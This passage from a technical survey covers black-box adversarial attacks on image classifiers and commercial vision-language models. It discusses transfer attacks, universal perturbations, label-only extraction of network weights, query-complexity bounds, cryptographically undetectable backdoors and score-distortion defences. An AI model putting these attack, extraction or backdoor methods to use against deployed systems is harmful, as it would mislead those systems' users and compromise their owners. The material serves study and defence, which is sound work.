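| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

To score an attack, Jia and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered picture and z in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or higher counted as a success. The average success rate was higher on six slightly older models, at 75.0%, but the researchers had chosen some of the attack's settings by testing them on those six, which is a form of access to the target. They didn't use the five models in the table to choose settings, so those five are the better test of an attack without access.

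An attack's measured success depends heavily on the scoring rule. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored their attack both with a judge model and by counting how many human-chosen keywords appeared in the target model's description. They used 100 image pairs and four versions of CLIP as surrogates.

| Target | Judge model | A quarter of keywords | Half of keywords | All keywords |
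|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

The attack often makes the model report the right kind of object but seldom the complete scene. Small samples add some uncertainty, since the attack by Jia and colleagues averaged 85.5% on the six older models for one set of 100 pairs, about ten points more than for all 1,000.

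Zhao and colleagues also found that a surrogate's gradient contains a lot of detail specific to that surrogate. They computed the gradient for two random crops of the same picture and compared the results where the crops overlapped. When the overlap was below about 80%, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was under 0.1. Their attack averages the gradient over ten crops at every step, which keeps mainly what the crops have in common. Yanpei Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once for the same reason. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), instead avoids fine detail by first matching a coarse version of z and then adding resolution in stages.

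Transfer also depends strongly on ε. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched several late layers of their surrogates instead of only the last one. Their success rate averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. On six of the ten, the average fell from 81.4% at ε = 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every transfer attack was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255. Both results make sense if the surrogates give only a rough direction and the attacker makes up for it with a larger perturbation.

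The altered pictures work for more than one question. When Nie and colleagues asked six models ordinary questions about them, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning, presumably because the reasoning starts from a misreading of the picture.

### One perturbation for many images

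A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. The attacker can prepare it before seeing the image to be attacked, and without knowing the decision boundary near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their method goes through a collection of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest addition to the pattern that does. The method adds this to the pattern, then shrinks the result if it exceeds the permitted size.

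With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness levels, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new photographs on six ImageNet networks. A pattern made on VGG-19 also transferred to the other five networks, changing more than half of the labels on each.

Such patterns exist because the boundary is oriented similarly near different photographs. The researchers collected the normal vectors at many images and found that a small subspace contained most of their variation. A random vector from the 100 most important directions changed the label of 38% of the images, compared with about 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. An attacker who knows this subspace can therefore do better than the √(d/m) law predicts for random directions.

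Making a universal perturbation therefore takes a lot of boundary information, gathered from hundreds or thousands of photographs. When the attacker uses the perturbation on another network, that information comes from both a different model and different images, so it is less precise and the perturbation needs a larger ε. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, a universal perturbation at 4/255 changed the label of only 7% of photographs on an ordinary ResNet-50, and about 1% or less on adversarially trained networks.

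### Patterns and movements chosen without a model

Universal perturbations often look like regular textures, which suggested that an attacker might draw them without using a network to compute them. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) made patterns with procedural noise, the formulas that computer-graphics artists use to produce clouds, wood and marble. A few parameters set the spacing and direction of each pattern. A single pattern could fool a network on up to 90% of images.

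The formula uses no gradient, but the choice of formula reflects earlier research on the boundaries of such networks. The stripes at the start of Square Attack are a similar case. The 90% figure also comes from the best patterns on the most vulnerable networks, and an attacker without access cannot tell which pattern is best for a given target. With access, the researchers adjusted the parameters based on the target's outputs and needed fewer than ten queries per success on average. They searched over a handful of parameters, whereas a search over pixels has many thousands of dimensions.

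Rotations and shifts need even less preparation. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. One random rotation and shift reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy from 76% to 63%. When they tried 775 combinations on each photograph and counted an error if the network misclassified any of the results, accuracy fell to 31%.

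The random choice uses no information about the boundary, and it adds an error on only about one photograph in eight. To find the combination that works, the attacker needs labels from the target, just as with the 60 to 80 versions of each deepfake. The changes are also enormous by the usual measures. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes by one stripe's width turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, the largest possible perturbation under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. People hardly notice because they do not judge pictures pixel by pixel. An attacker can cross the boundary this way without knowing where it is if the only rule is that the true class must stay the same, but not if the perturbation must also stay within a small ε.

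### What real attackers do

Criminals trying to evade a classifier have no reason to keep their changes within a limit ε. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research on adversarial examples with attacks on working systems. They studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login pages that imitate a known company's site. The detector examined each page's appearance, including its logo. The researchers went through a hundred pages it had trouble classifying and found simple tricks. Some attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched the logo, and others had left it out, written the company's name in a different style or put a pattern behind it. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used a surrogate model or computed a gradient.

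A sample of this kind cannot show that no attacker does, because it comes from a single detector and an analyst looking at a page will notice a blurred logo much sooner than a faint perturbation. But the simple tricks make sense for phishers, because their pages have to convince hurried visitors, who may well overlook a stretched logo. They can therefore make far larger changes than those in most research. They can also put up many versions cheaply and see which ones browsers or mail filters block, and each block gives them a label from the target even if nobody records it as a query.

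These attackers know something about the classifier, since they would have little reason to blur a logo unless they expected the detector to check for one. They don't know where the boundary is, so they compensate by making large changes and trying repeatedly.

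## Can the boundary reveal the whole model?

A surrogate trained on a target's labels only approximates the target. But for one common kind of network, an attacker who sees only labels can in principle calculate the network's weights. The attacker then has a working copy and can run any white-box attack on it without querying the target again.

The method comes from cryptography. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) compares a neural network to a block cipher, which also alternates linear and nonlinear steps. Recovering the network's weights is then like recovering a secret key by choosing what to encrypt. The attack relies entirely on the shape of the decision boundary.

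### A boundary made of flat pieces

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, plus a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network, the neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, every score is a linear function of the input and the decision boundary is flat. Where a neuron switches, the linear function changes and the boundary usually bends.

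To see this, add one neuron to the two-class example. The neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − 2, and the score of A rises by twice its output. The margin of A over B becomes

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 + 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2).

Below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 the neuron is off, and the boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 as before. Above the line the neuron is on, and the boundary is 5x₁ + 6x₂ = 9. The two pieces meet at (3, −1), where the normal vector changes from (3, 4) to (5, 6).

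The neuron also switches at all the other points on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, but the label stays the same there, so an attacker who sees only labels can detect the neuron only from the bends in the decision boundary.

### From bends to weights

To find a bend in the boundary, the attacker locates one boundary point by binary search, finds a second nearby, and follows the straight line through both until it leaves the boundary. The boundary bends there, and the attacker then measures the normal vector on each side.

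This measurement must be precise, unlike the rough estimates in HopSkipJump. From the boundary point (2, −0.25), the attacker steps 0.04 to the right, off the boundary, and finds by binary search that a step of 0.03 down returns to it. The normal vector's coordinates are therefore in the ratio 3 to 4. An image of d numbers takes d − 1 such searches, or 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

The two normal vectors at a bend differ by a multiple of the neuron's weights. In the example, (5, 6) − (3, 4) = 2 × (1, 1). But labels reveal only the directions of the normal vectors, not their lengths, so the attacker cannot do this subtraction. From one bend, the attacker can learn only that the weights lie in the plane that the two normal vectors span.

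A second bend caused by the same neuron gives another such plane. If the input has at least three dimensions and the planes differ, they intersect in a single line, and the neuron's weights must point along it. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that two bends are enough in this case for a neuron in the first layer.

In two dimensions the planes coincide, but the positions of the bends still help identify the neuron. Suppose there is a third class, C, with the score 2x₂ + 4. Its boundary with A bends at (0, 2). The line through (0, 2) and (3, −1) is x₁ + x₂ = 2, so the neuron has weights (1, 1) and bias −2, up to a common factor.

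The attacker doesn't know which bends come from the same neuron. Planes from two different first-layer neurons hardly ever share a line when the input has many dimensions, so the attacker can sort the bends by testing pairs. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. Recovering deeper layers takes more bends, because a bend doesn't reveal the next layer's weight for a neuron that is off there.

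Labels leave a few details of the model undetermined. Doubling a neuron's weights and bias while halving the weights applied to its output changes no score, and neither does reordering the neurons in a layer. These changes, like rescaling the scores, leave the boundary the same, so they don't matter to someone making adversarial examples.

### Which side is on?

The common factor can also be negative. Weights of (−1, −1) with a bias of 2 give the same line x₁ + x₂ = 2, but the neuron is active below the line instead of above it. This changes the network, so the attacker has to find the right sign for every neuron. A label-only attack from 2024 tried every combination of signs. The demonstrations used networks with at most four neurons, and a layer of 256 neurons would require trying up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

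Carlini and colleagues instead walk along the boundary in both directions from a bend, until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the first neuron is on, its output also feeds into the later neurons, so they tend to switch sooner. If a short step changes the sum inside the first neuron by s, the changes in the other neurons of its layer together also have a length of about s. The layer's output therefore changes by about √(s² + s²) ≈ 1.4s when the first neuron is on, and by about s when it is off. The measured ratio was about 1.2 in the middle layers of their test network.

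The shorter walk counts as a vote for "on". Single votes are often wrong, so the attack takes a majority over many bends. If a share 0.5 + δ of the votes is correct, the number needed to limit the chance of error to α is about

ln(1/α) / 2δ².

For a 1% chance of error, this gives about 920 votes if 55% of them are correct and 2,600 if 53% are. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found accuracies of about 53% in the deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers. Some of the resulting wrong signs looked so certain that an attacker would still have had to try 2⁵² combinations to get every sign right.

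Two methods published in September 2026 avoid the walk by comparing the normal vectors at each bend. If v is the normal vector on the off side, the one on the on side is v + γw, where w is the neuron's weights and γ is some number. Its squared length is

‖v‖² + 2γ⟨v,w⟩ + γ²‖w‖².

The middle term is positive about as often as negative, so it roughly cancels over many bends, while the last term is always positive. The normal vector on the on side is therefore longer on average. The two vectors differ only along w, so the longer one makes the smaller angle with the line along w. The attacker can measure this angle without knowing either vector's length. In the example, the angle is 8 degrees on the off side and 5 degrees on the on side.

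Tang and colleagues use the lengths. Given the correct earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the layer under attack, they recovered all 512 signs in the eight-layer network using a system of linear equations. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses the angles, corrected for distortion by the earlier layers. On an MNIST network, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, while the walking method found 337 from the same bends. The angle method needs no further queries, because the attacker has already measured the normal vectors to find the weights.

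### A network with 935,370 parameters

Carlini and colleagues presented their attack at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2025. Their test network for CIFAR-10 had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters (weights and biases). They recovered the weights, usually to 18 bits of precision or more, and the signs of all 832 neurons. They also argued that the attack takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries, meaning that both grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Trying every combination of signs would take twice as long for each additional neuron.

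The experiment tested the parts of the attack separately and used information that would be harder to get from labels alone. To save time, the researchers computed normal vectors from the network's own gradients. They also assumed that all earlier layers were known perfectly, and their total running time excluded sorting the bends. Ito and colleagues later pointed out that the sign recovery on this trained network was also white-box, because it read the neurons' switches from inside the network. The result is good evidence that the boundary's shape determines the weights of a network this size, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could extract them.

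Sorting the bends was a serious obstacle until August 2026. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that the original method would need 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network with the same design. They instead use each bend to calculate a vector that points in almost the same direction as the neuron's weights or almost the opposite direction. Two bends from the same neuron give nearly parallel vectors, which a single inner product can detect. With this method, recovering the first layer's unsigned weights took 6.4 hours, though the researchers still used the network's gradients to find the bends.

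They worked from labels alone on a smaller MNIST network with 64 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. They recovered the unsigned weights of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the partial third layer took 4.9 billion. They also made the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A convolutional layer applies the same weights across the image, so bends from different positions help determine the same few weights. Recovering the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 took 2.1 billion queries.

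### Is the cost really polynomial?

The attack can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs where the neuron switches on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that some neurons almost never switch. If a neuron is off for one input in a million, the attacker needs to try about a million random inputs to find one that turns it off.

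They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and fed them random noise. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was on most often and the one that was off most often. The chance that an input would put these neurons in their rarer state shrank exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched, so the number of queries needed to recover every neuron should grow exponentially with depth.

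A neuron that is always off does no harm because it contributes nothing to the scores, but one that is always on affects every later layer. When the researchers left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer, the weights they recovered in the tenth were slightly wrong. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off.

The same paper offers a remedy. A neuron that is always on acts as a linear step, so its weights combine with those of the next layer and affect the bends there. The attacker can recover these combinations from the next layer's bends and leave out the ReLU for those neurons in the copy. The copy then gives the same labels as the target as long as those neurons stay on.

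With known methods, recovering every weight of a deep network can take exponentially many queries, but making a copy that behaves the same on almost every input may not need that many. Such a copy is enough for making adversarial examples, provided that the neurons it treats as always on also stay on near the photographs under attack. The researchers measured this on noise, and photographs could behave differently. They also observed the exponential trend in particular networks using a particular search, and did not prove that every attack needs so many queries.

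### A complete attack from labels

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues carried out every step using labels alone, which nobody had done before on trained deep ReLU networks. Their targets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with four or six hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs. Because the inputs were noise, these figures do not directly measure how well the copies would work for attacks on real digits.

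Carlini and colleagues had recently added a complete label-only demonstration, but on an untrained, artificial network with 32 inputs, whose specially constructed weights made the signs much easier to find. On CIFAR-10, even with help from the targets' gradients and weights, Biswas and colleagues built copies that agreed with the two targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers in the network and the number of neurons in each. They also assume that the network calculates with high precision and accepts any list of numbers as input, including brightnesses below black or between two ordinary levels. The rounding in ordinary image files already hampers HopSkipJump, and it is far too coarse for measuring normal vectors this precisely.

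The attack by Ito and colleagues took 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. It used nearly all of them to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. At Clarifai's 2018 price, copying a four-layer network would cost about $13 million and copying a six-layer network about $250 million, though the networks have only about 14,000 parameters.

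Attacking a single image takes far fewer queries than copying the model. HopSkipJump fooled one MNIST network on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries each. At that rate, even the copy that needed fewer queries would save queries overall only if the attacker had more than five million digits to attack. An attacker with that many digits could also train an approximate surrogate with a few thousand queries. The exact copy would be more useful if ε were too small for the surrogate's directions to work, or if the attacker wanted to steal the model itself.

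## What is the least an attacker must learn?

Known label-only attacks need from a few dozen to many thousands of queries per image, but a better method might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for the minimum number of queries any attacker would need, and found that it depends on how hard the decision boundary is to guess in advance.

### An attacker limited only by queries

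In this setting, the attacker has unlimited computing power. The attacker knows the task, including the true class of every input and how often each input occurs, and the learning algorithm that produced the classifier. The only secrets are the training examples and any random choices the algorithm made. The attacker sends queries, each of which returns one of two labels, and then commits to a single rule that moves every possible input by at most ε.

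Głuch and Urbanke compare an attacker who relies on queries with a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier exactly. The query-based attacker must reach at least half the error rate that a white-box attacker could, for 99% of the training sets the algorithm might have received. For example, if a white-box attacker could get 40% of inputs mislabelled, including those the classifier gets wrong anyway, the query-based attacker must reach 20%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can do this. An attacker without access has zero queries and a white-box attacker has in effect an unlimited number, so the definition puts both on one scale.

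### Counting the answers

One yes-or-no answer has two possible values, and q answers together have at most 2^q. An attacker with a fixed strategy always does the same thing after the same answers, and can therefore end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training could have produced. Then 2^q rules together work against at most a fraction 2^q × p. To succeed with a probability of 1 − κ, the attacker needs

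q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/p).

This is the paper's main theorem. Głuch and Urbanke prove it using entropy, which measures how many yes-or-no questions it takes on average to identify a random outcome. The count above gives the same bound.

For example, let p be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 100 queries. With 90 queries, the chance of success is at most 2⁹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, and each further query doubles that limit. More computing power does not help, because the limit holds however the attacker chooses the queries.

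More informative answers lower the minimum number of queries. A label from a thousand classes contains up to about 10 bits, so about 10 queries could be enough in this example. If each query returned a 32-bit confidence score, the minimum would be 4.

The number of queries an attacker needs can also be far above the bound. Suppose an image has exactly one adversarial example, which is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 places. A guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the bound is 10 queries. But each query tests only one place, and the answer is nearly always no, so a 99% chance of success takes 1,013 queries. An answer gives the attacker a full bit only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

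### Many gaps or one line

Głuch and Urbanke applied the theorem to a task with two parallel lines, each m units long and a distance z apart. Each line is a separate class. The training set has about m random points on each line. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. It makes mistakes near long gaps in the training data, where the closest training point can be on the wrong line.

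The limit ε is z/10, or 0.3 if the lines are 3 units apart. Assuming the opposite line has no gaps, moving a point 0.3 straight towards it changes the point's label only if no training point on its own line is within 2.68 units. This requires a gap longer than 5.37 units, and only about 1 gap in 214 is that long. An attacker who knows where the gap is can do better by moving points diagonally towards its middle. In a gap of 5.7 units, diagonal moves fool the classifier along a stretch of 0.57 units, compared with 0.33 units for straight moves.

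To know whether to move left or right, the attacker has to locate the gap, and finding one gap gives no information about the others. Głuch and Urbanke prove that if the lines are far enough apart, the chance that a fixed rule comes close to the best possible error falls exponentially as m grows. The bound depends on the logarithm of this chance, so the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m.

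However, the proof covers only attackers who must reach more than three quarters of the best possible error, while the definition requires only half. The difference matters because, when the lines are 3 units apart, an attacker can reach about 80% of the best error without queries by moving every point straight across, and needs queries only for the rest. The 80% figure is a rough estimate that again ignores gaps in the opposite line.

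A different learning algorithm makes the same task much easier to attack. If the algorithm separates the two classes with a straight line, two points determine the boundary, and the attacker can find them with one binary search near each end. At ten queries per search, 20 queries are enough whether m is a hundred or a million. A support vector machine, which chooses the line as far as possible from both classes, leaves no adversarial examples within z/10 if m is large. The best possible error is then zero, so reaching half of it takes no queries and the query complexity is zero.

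### A boundary with an unknown direction

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network on another task, telling apart points on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network squares the sums in its hidden layer, and its decision boundary here is an ellipsoid. Its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet moving inputs by 0.18 was enough to make it mislabel half of them.

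The region between an ellipsoid and a sphere has a complicated shape, so Głuch and Urbanke studied a simpler model. In it, all the errors lie in one round cap that covers 1% of one sphere and faces a random direction. If the cap is on the inner sphere, then in 500 dimensions its edge is only 0.10 from the plane that cuts the sphere in half, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any plane through its centre. A perturbation of size ε = 0.10 can therefore move half of the points on that sphere into the cap.

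The attacker can find the cap's direction by querying random points on both spheres and averaging the misclassified ones. Each of these points is shifted slightly towards the middle of the cap and is otherwise random, so averaging partly cancels the randomness. The attacker then moves every input in the direction of the average. For d = 500, about 70 misclassified points should be enough to reach half of the best possible error. Since only 1% of the points on the sphere are misclassified, this takes about 7,000 queries on each sphere. The number of queries is proportional to d.

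Any attack on the model that must come close to the best possible error needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. Suppose two caps face directions nearly at right angles. Some inputs can reach either cap, but no single move takes them into both, so no rule can be nearly perfect for both caps. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of random directions are nearly at right angles, so one rule can be nearly perfect for only an exponentially small share of possible caps. Taking the logarithm, as before, gives this minimum number of queries.

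The table shows how firmly Głuch and Urbanke established each result. "Order m" means proportional to m, with an unspecified constant.

| Classifier | Queries needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, two lines | at least order m | proof, for more than three quarters of the best error |
| Straight line, two lines | two binary searches | informal argument |
| One random cap, spheres | at least order d | proof, for nearly all of the best error |
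| One random cap, spheres | at most order d | proof, for half of the best error |
| Quadratic network, spheres | between order d and order d² | conjecture |

The upper figure for quadratic networks comes from counting the numbers that describe an ellipsoid (125,250 in 500 dimensions). The lower figure is based on the assumption that an ellipsoid is at least as hard to guess as a single cap, which is plausible but unproved.

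### One rule for every input, or one input at a time

Głuch and Urbanke based their definition on surrogate attacks like the one by Papernot and colleagues, who sent all their queries first and could then attack any number of digits. Most label-only attacks instead send new queries for each image, so a classifier with a high query complexity may offer little protection against them.

To attack one chosen input in the nearest-neighbour task, an attacker can query a dozen evenly spaced points on the half of the circle of radius ε that faces the other line. One of these queries will land in the region of errors unless that region covers only a small part of the half-circle. The number of queries doesn't grow with m, because the attacker can ignore every gap except the one around the chosen input.

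The counting argument also gives a minimum for a single image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at a known distance r from a flat boundary whose normal vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If ε is 10r, a fixed step of length ε crosses the boundary with a probability of about 1 in 70 million, so any label-only attacker needs at least about 25 queries for an even chance of success. HopSkipJump combines the labels from random directions at the boundary to estimate the normal vector. Here, 48 directions give an accurate enough estimate on average, and binary search adds perhaps 10 to 20 queries. If ε is only 2r, the minimum is about 640 queries, and the same method needs about 1,600 directions. Existing methods are therefore within a factor of two or three of the minimum when the boundary's direction is completely unknown.

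*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) counts the queries an attacker needs to find an adversarial example for every input in a given set that has one. The attacker knows what type of classifier the target is. Suppose the target is a linear classifier of inputs with two coordinates, and there is a limit on the ℓ1 size of a change, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes to both coordinates. The permitted changes then form a diamond around the input. Five queries per input are enough, one at the input and one at each corner, because any line that cuts off part of the diamond also cuts off a corner.

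Under the ℓ2 measure, the permitted changes form a disc, and no finite number of queries is always enough, because the boundary could cut off a thin sliver of the disc that contains none of the tested points. In the two-class example, the boundary is 1.6 away from (3, 1). If ε is 1.65, an arc of 28 degrees on the edge of the disc has the label B, and 13 evenly spaced queries are certain to hit it. If ε is 1.601, the arc shrinks to 4 degrees and the attacker needs 89 queries.

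If the attacker may exceed the limit slightly, a perfect attack needs only a finite number of queries, placed at the corners of a regular polygon drawn around the disc. For a permitted excess of 1%, 23 corners are enough, and the number grows only in proportion to 1/√γ as the permitted excess γ shrinks. But this does not work for every simple classifier. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns one label to a single point and the other label everywhere else. Even with some tolerance, no finite number of queries can rule out that the point is within the limit.

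They also prove that attacking and learning are connected. Suppose an attacker can find all the adversarial examples with a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs, without querying outside the permitted changes. A defender can then use the same queries as extra training data. For types of classifier that satisfy a technical condition, if a perfectly robust classifier of that type exists, learning a robust classifier then takes only modestly more examples than learning an ordinary one. Where robust learning takes far more data, the attacker must therefore need many queries too.

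### Attackers who can guess the boundary

An attacker who learns the training set and the random choices can repeat the training and obtain the exact classifier without querying it. The nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest example, because it consists only of its training set.

Partial knowledge also helps. Suppose the training data are public and the only secret is a 32-bit random seed. Training can then produce at most 2³² different classifiers, and each has at least one rule that works. The fraction p is then at least 2⁻³², so the entropy bound cannot exceed 32 queries, however large the network is.

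An attacker who knows the task and the learning algorithm may not need to repeat the training exactly. They can train other networks the same way and look for perturbations that work on most of them. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, large pixel perturbations made on some networks worked almost as well on others that differed only in their random initialization. If one rule works against half of the networks that training could produce, then p is one half and the bound is at most one query. So even if ordinary image networks differ in billions of details, an attacker may not need to learn much about any particular one.

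Transfer also weakens another of the theorems in the paper, which links security to accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the share of inputs with an error within ε. Suppose that, for any point within ε of the data, at most a fraction Cδ of the classifiers that training could produce get it wrong. Then, if these error rates hold for at least 99% of training sets, the query complexity is at least

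log₂(η / 3Cδ).

With η at one half and C at 1, the bound is about 4 queries for an error rate of 1% and about 64 for an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when attackers have few queries. But the condition requires different classifiers to make mistakes in different places. If 80% of the possible networks mislabel the same altered photograph, Cδ must be at least 0.8, so the bound is negative and gives no protection.

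### Adversarial examples that only a key holder can find

A bound on queries does not protect a model whose weights the attacker already has. But the attacker must still compute an adversarial example from those weights, which can be practically impossible. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts a classifier as robust if no attacker with realistic computing power can find adversarial examples much more often than some base rate, even if such examples exist. In the paper's construction, each genuine input contains a digital signature that the classifier checks. An attacker who alters the input cannot produce a matching signature.

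*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures for the opposite purpose, to create adversarial examples that only one person can find. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message with a string of n bits that depends on the whole message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but no efficient method can forge one without the secret key. Such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography assumes.

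The construction starts from any two-class classifier. It treats part of each input as a message, n other bits as a possible signature, and one more bit as a requested label. If the signature is valid for the message and the requested label, the new classifier returns that label. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer. The holder of the secret key can therefore get either label for any input by changing at most n + 1 bits.

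A 512-bit signature and the requested label could fit in the lowest bits of 513 pixel values in a 224-by-224 photograph. Each value would change by at most one brightness level out of 255, and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation would be at most 0.09. Every photograph would therefore have an adversarial example that no one could distinguish from it by eye.

An attacker without the secret key cannot find any of these examples, even with all the weights. The weights include the public key, so they determine exactly which inputs have valid signatures, but finding one would mean forging a signature. Gradients don't help, because a signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as a random one. Unlike gradient masking, this obstacle has no practical way around it, because any efficient attack would also break the signature scheme.

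If the original classifier had ordinary adversarial examples, almost all of them remain in the new classifier, and PGD can still find them. If the original had none within the limit, every input to the new classifier has an adversarial example, but only the key holder can find one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that seeing the key holder's examples does not help anyone make a new one.

A person who inspects the weights may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another construction that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained network, even with full access to the weights. It hides a secret direction, the key, in the random first layer of a small network, and adding this direction to any input flips the label. Anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can compute the key by subtracting one from the other. The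 construction also does not reserve adversarial examples for the key holder, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key holder.

Bogdanov and colleagues have since proved that, for a class of deep networks, the key holder has a large advantage over everyone else in finding a different kind of adversarial example. The key holder can change an input while barely changing the network's output, when a change of that size should have moved the output much further. This could hide a real difference from the classifier, but it doesn't move an input across the decision boundary. The networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and their later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,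 the key holder's advantage grows exponentially with the ratio of the first layer's inputs to its outputs.

The result also implies that even a network of this type that nobody has tampered with contains pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. Researchers have no comparable proof that the usual kind of adversarial example is hard to find in ordinary image classifiers, where an attacker with the weights usually finds one within seconds.

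## Can a defender keep the boundary secret?

A defender can keep a classifier's weights private, but each answer the classifier gives reveals some information about its decision boundary. Defenders have tried to make the answers less informative, less reliable or harder to collect. These measures can make an attack much more difficult, but they do nothing against adversarial examples that transfer from a surrogate, because an attacker can make those without querying the classifier.

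### Returning labels only

A service can return only the top label and withhold the scores. Its accuracy stays the same, but honest users can no longer tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. This matters to a doctor who wants to act only on confident answers, or to a system that flags an input as possibly unfamiliar when the top two scores are close.

In 2018, hiding the classifier's scores meant that the targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries. Hiding scores gives much less protection now, since the label-only DPAttack needs only a few dozen queries for a typical photograph, although its untargeted task is easier because any wrong label counts as success.

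### Distorting the scores

A service can also return scores that are wrong in a controlled way. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of a network's scores by a positive random number m and draw a new m for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes becomes

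p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m.

If m ranges from 0.5 to 10, a 60% confidence in a two-class problem can appear as anything from 55% to 98%. In the two-class example, the margin is 8 at (3, 1) and 8.3 at (3.1, 1). If m is 5 for the first query and 3 for the second, the attacker sees margins of 40 and 24.9 and concludes that the step to the right moved the input much closer to the boundary, when it actually moved the input farther away.

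The table gives the success rates of three score-based attacks on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with at most 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. It includes three defences that add random noise to the image, to the network's internal values or to the scores. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

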